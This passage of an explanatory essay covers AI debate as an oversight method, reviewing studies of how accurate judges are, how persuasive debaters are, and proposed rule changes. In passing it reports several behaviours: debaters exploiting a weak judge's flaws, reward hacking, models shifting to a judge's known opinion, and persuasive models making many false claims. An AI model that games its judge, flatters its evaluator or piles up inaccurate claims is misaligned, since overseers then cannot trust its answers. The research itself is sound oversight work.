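Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges 4.7 points more often, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate. The abstract presents the 4.7 points as the sceptical judges' improvement, but it is the difference between debate and consultancy.

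Mainstream judges moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions with either method, but from the right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate therefore corrected no more of this group's mistakes than consultancy did, and its whole advantage was that fewer judges gave up a right answer. A consultant arguing for a falsehood had no opponent, and across both groups it persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

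Debate corrected about 43% of the mainstream judges' initial errors (c × j in the formula) and overturned about 13% of their correct answers (h). Debate still helped because these judges started with an error rate of 36%. If their error rate had started at 20% and the other two rates had stayed the same, debate would have raised it slightly, to about 22%.

The rates would probably not stay the same, because judges who know more may also be harder to mislead. These judges also had opinions about COVID-19 to defend, unlike a judge who has never seen the source. The comparison still shows that a debate needs a low rate of false corrections as well as a high rate of true ones, especially when the first reading is usually right. The paper also tested debates about climate claims, but only with models as judges.

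Model judges respond very differently to debate. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic before judging. After the debate, the share of these judges that chose the correct statement rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures may understate how open the models are to correction, because a judge that keeps an assigned belief is partly following its instructions. They still suggest that j depends heavily on the choice of judge.

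### Debaters that believe their mistakes

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie applies to debaters who know they are wrong. A debater that has misread a source does not know it is wrong and may argue for its mistake as convincingly as an honest opponent argues for the truth.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models' beliefs affect how they debate. They asked four models moral and other subjective questions, five times each and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated each model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

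All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the theory of debate, because a debater defending something it thinks is false is at a disadvantage. But the same result is a problem when sources are misread, because a debater that sincerely misunderstands a document would have the advantage of believing what it argues.

The advantage of arguing for a belief may not come from sincerity, however. Over repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer 84.5% of the time, largely regardless of who argued for it, so it apparently favored certain answers already. If the debaters tended to favor the same answers, those arguing for their beliefs were often defending the answer the judge already preferred. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the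 advantage made verdicts more accurate.

GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without being told which one matched the model's belief. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and to find more evidence in them. A judge who rewards the debater with more citations could therefore favour the one arguing against its own belief.

Letting debaters choose their positions, as the 2018 proposal does, brings another problem. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, the model often switched to the judge's side, which it rarely did without such a description. Two debaters that knew a judge's opinions might both argue for what the judge already believed, and the judge would then hear no opposing case.

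### Persuasion and accuracy

Training debaters to win rewards them for being persuasive. If persuasive models make more false claims, their opponents will have more to correct.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such a trade-off. In the study, 19 models talked with nearly 77,000 British adults about political issues, and another model with web search checked the claims. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other strategy tested, but it made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

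The number of false claims grew faster than the error rate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. Conversations in the most persuasive set-ups averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6. In a debate, an opponent with a few short turns could not answer them all.

The falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the set-ups, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without a significant effect on persuasion. An honest debater should therefore be able to compete by making many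 true claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar evidence from a comparison of AI persuaders with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and differences in the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a persuasive model need not be inaccurate.

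Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A judge is therefore unlikely to find the errors without an opponent's help. This result does not measure j, because nobody in these conversations pointed out the false claims, and a listener who misses an error on their own might still accept a good correction.

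Limiting turn length may make the opponent's task easier. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over coached champion debaters disappeared. Debate experiments often limit turns to 100 or 150 words, which may have a similar effect. But both studies measured changes in political opinion after a conversation with one persuader, so their results may not carry over to a judge who hears two sides and decides a question of fact.

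### Changes to the rules and the debaters

Longer excerpts would make it harder to quote out of context, but only if the missing context is near the quoted passage. They also take the judge more time to read. No hidden-text debate appears to have varied only the length of the quotations. The closest test is the experiment with digits, in which the honest debater won slightly more often with six pixels than with four.

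A more targeted change would let debaters add the text around an opponent's quotation without it counting toward their own word limit. Existing rules usually let them quote the next sentence, but this leaves fewer words for their other arguments. Alternatively, the quote tool could automatically show the sentences on either side of every quotation. In the example of Mara and the android, the judge would then see that she locked up its power cell, even if the honest debater had missed this. Nobody appears to have tested either version, and the automatic one would not show a qualification that comes ten pages later.

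Kenton and colleagues found that judges do best when they can read the whole source, but debate is meant for cases where this is impractical. A compromise would be to let the judge open the source at one disputed point. In the closest experiment, giving the judge one or two fact checks made verdicts worse, partly because the judge checked statements that were true but irrelevant, and partly because the program that answered the checks made mistakes. Opening the source would avoid the program's mistakes, but the judge could still choose irrelevant statements to check.

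The opponent could instead choose which point to check. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which Alice and Bob debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. Most claims therefore need no check, as long as the opponent knows the source and can make the one check that matters. Irving and colleagues played this game only informally and found it very hard to lie.

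Several teams have also trained debaters, as the original proposal intended, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper summarises three results. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to debate against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy. Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are given. These results do not show whether training made the debaters quote or interpret sources more faithfully.

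Debaters from different developers might share fewer misreadings than two copies of one model. The 2025 study of debaters' beliefs paired different models, but it had no correct answers to check against, so it could not show whether mixed pairs catch more errors. There is some evidence that mixing models helps judges. In the 2026 experiments, panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance.

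Human judges did better when they voted, as the 2018 proposal had also suggested. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the human judges did not significantly improve accuracy. Voting can offset one judge's failure to credit a correction, but it cannot help if neither debater quoted the passage that mattered.
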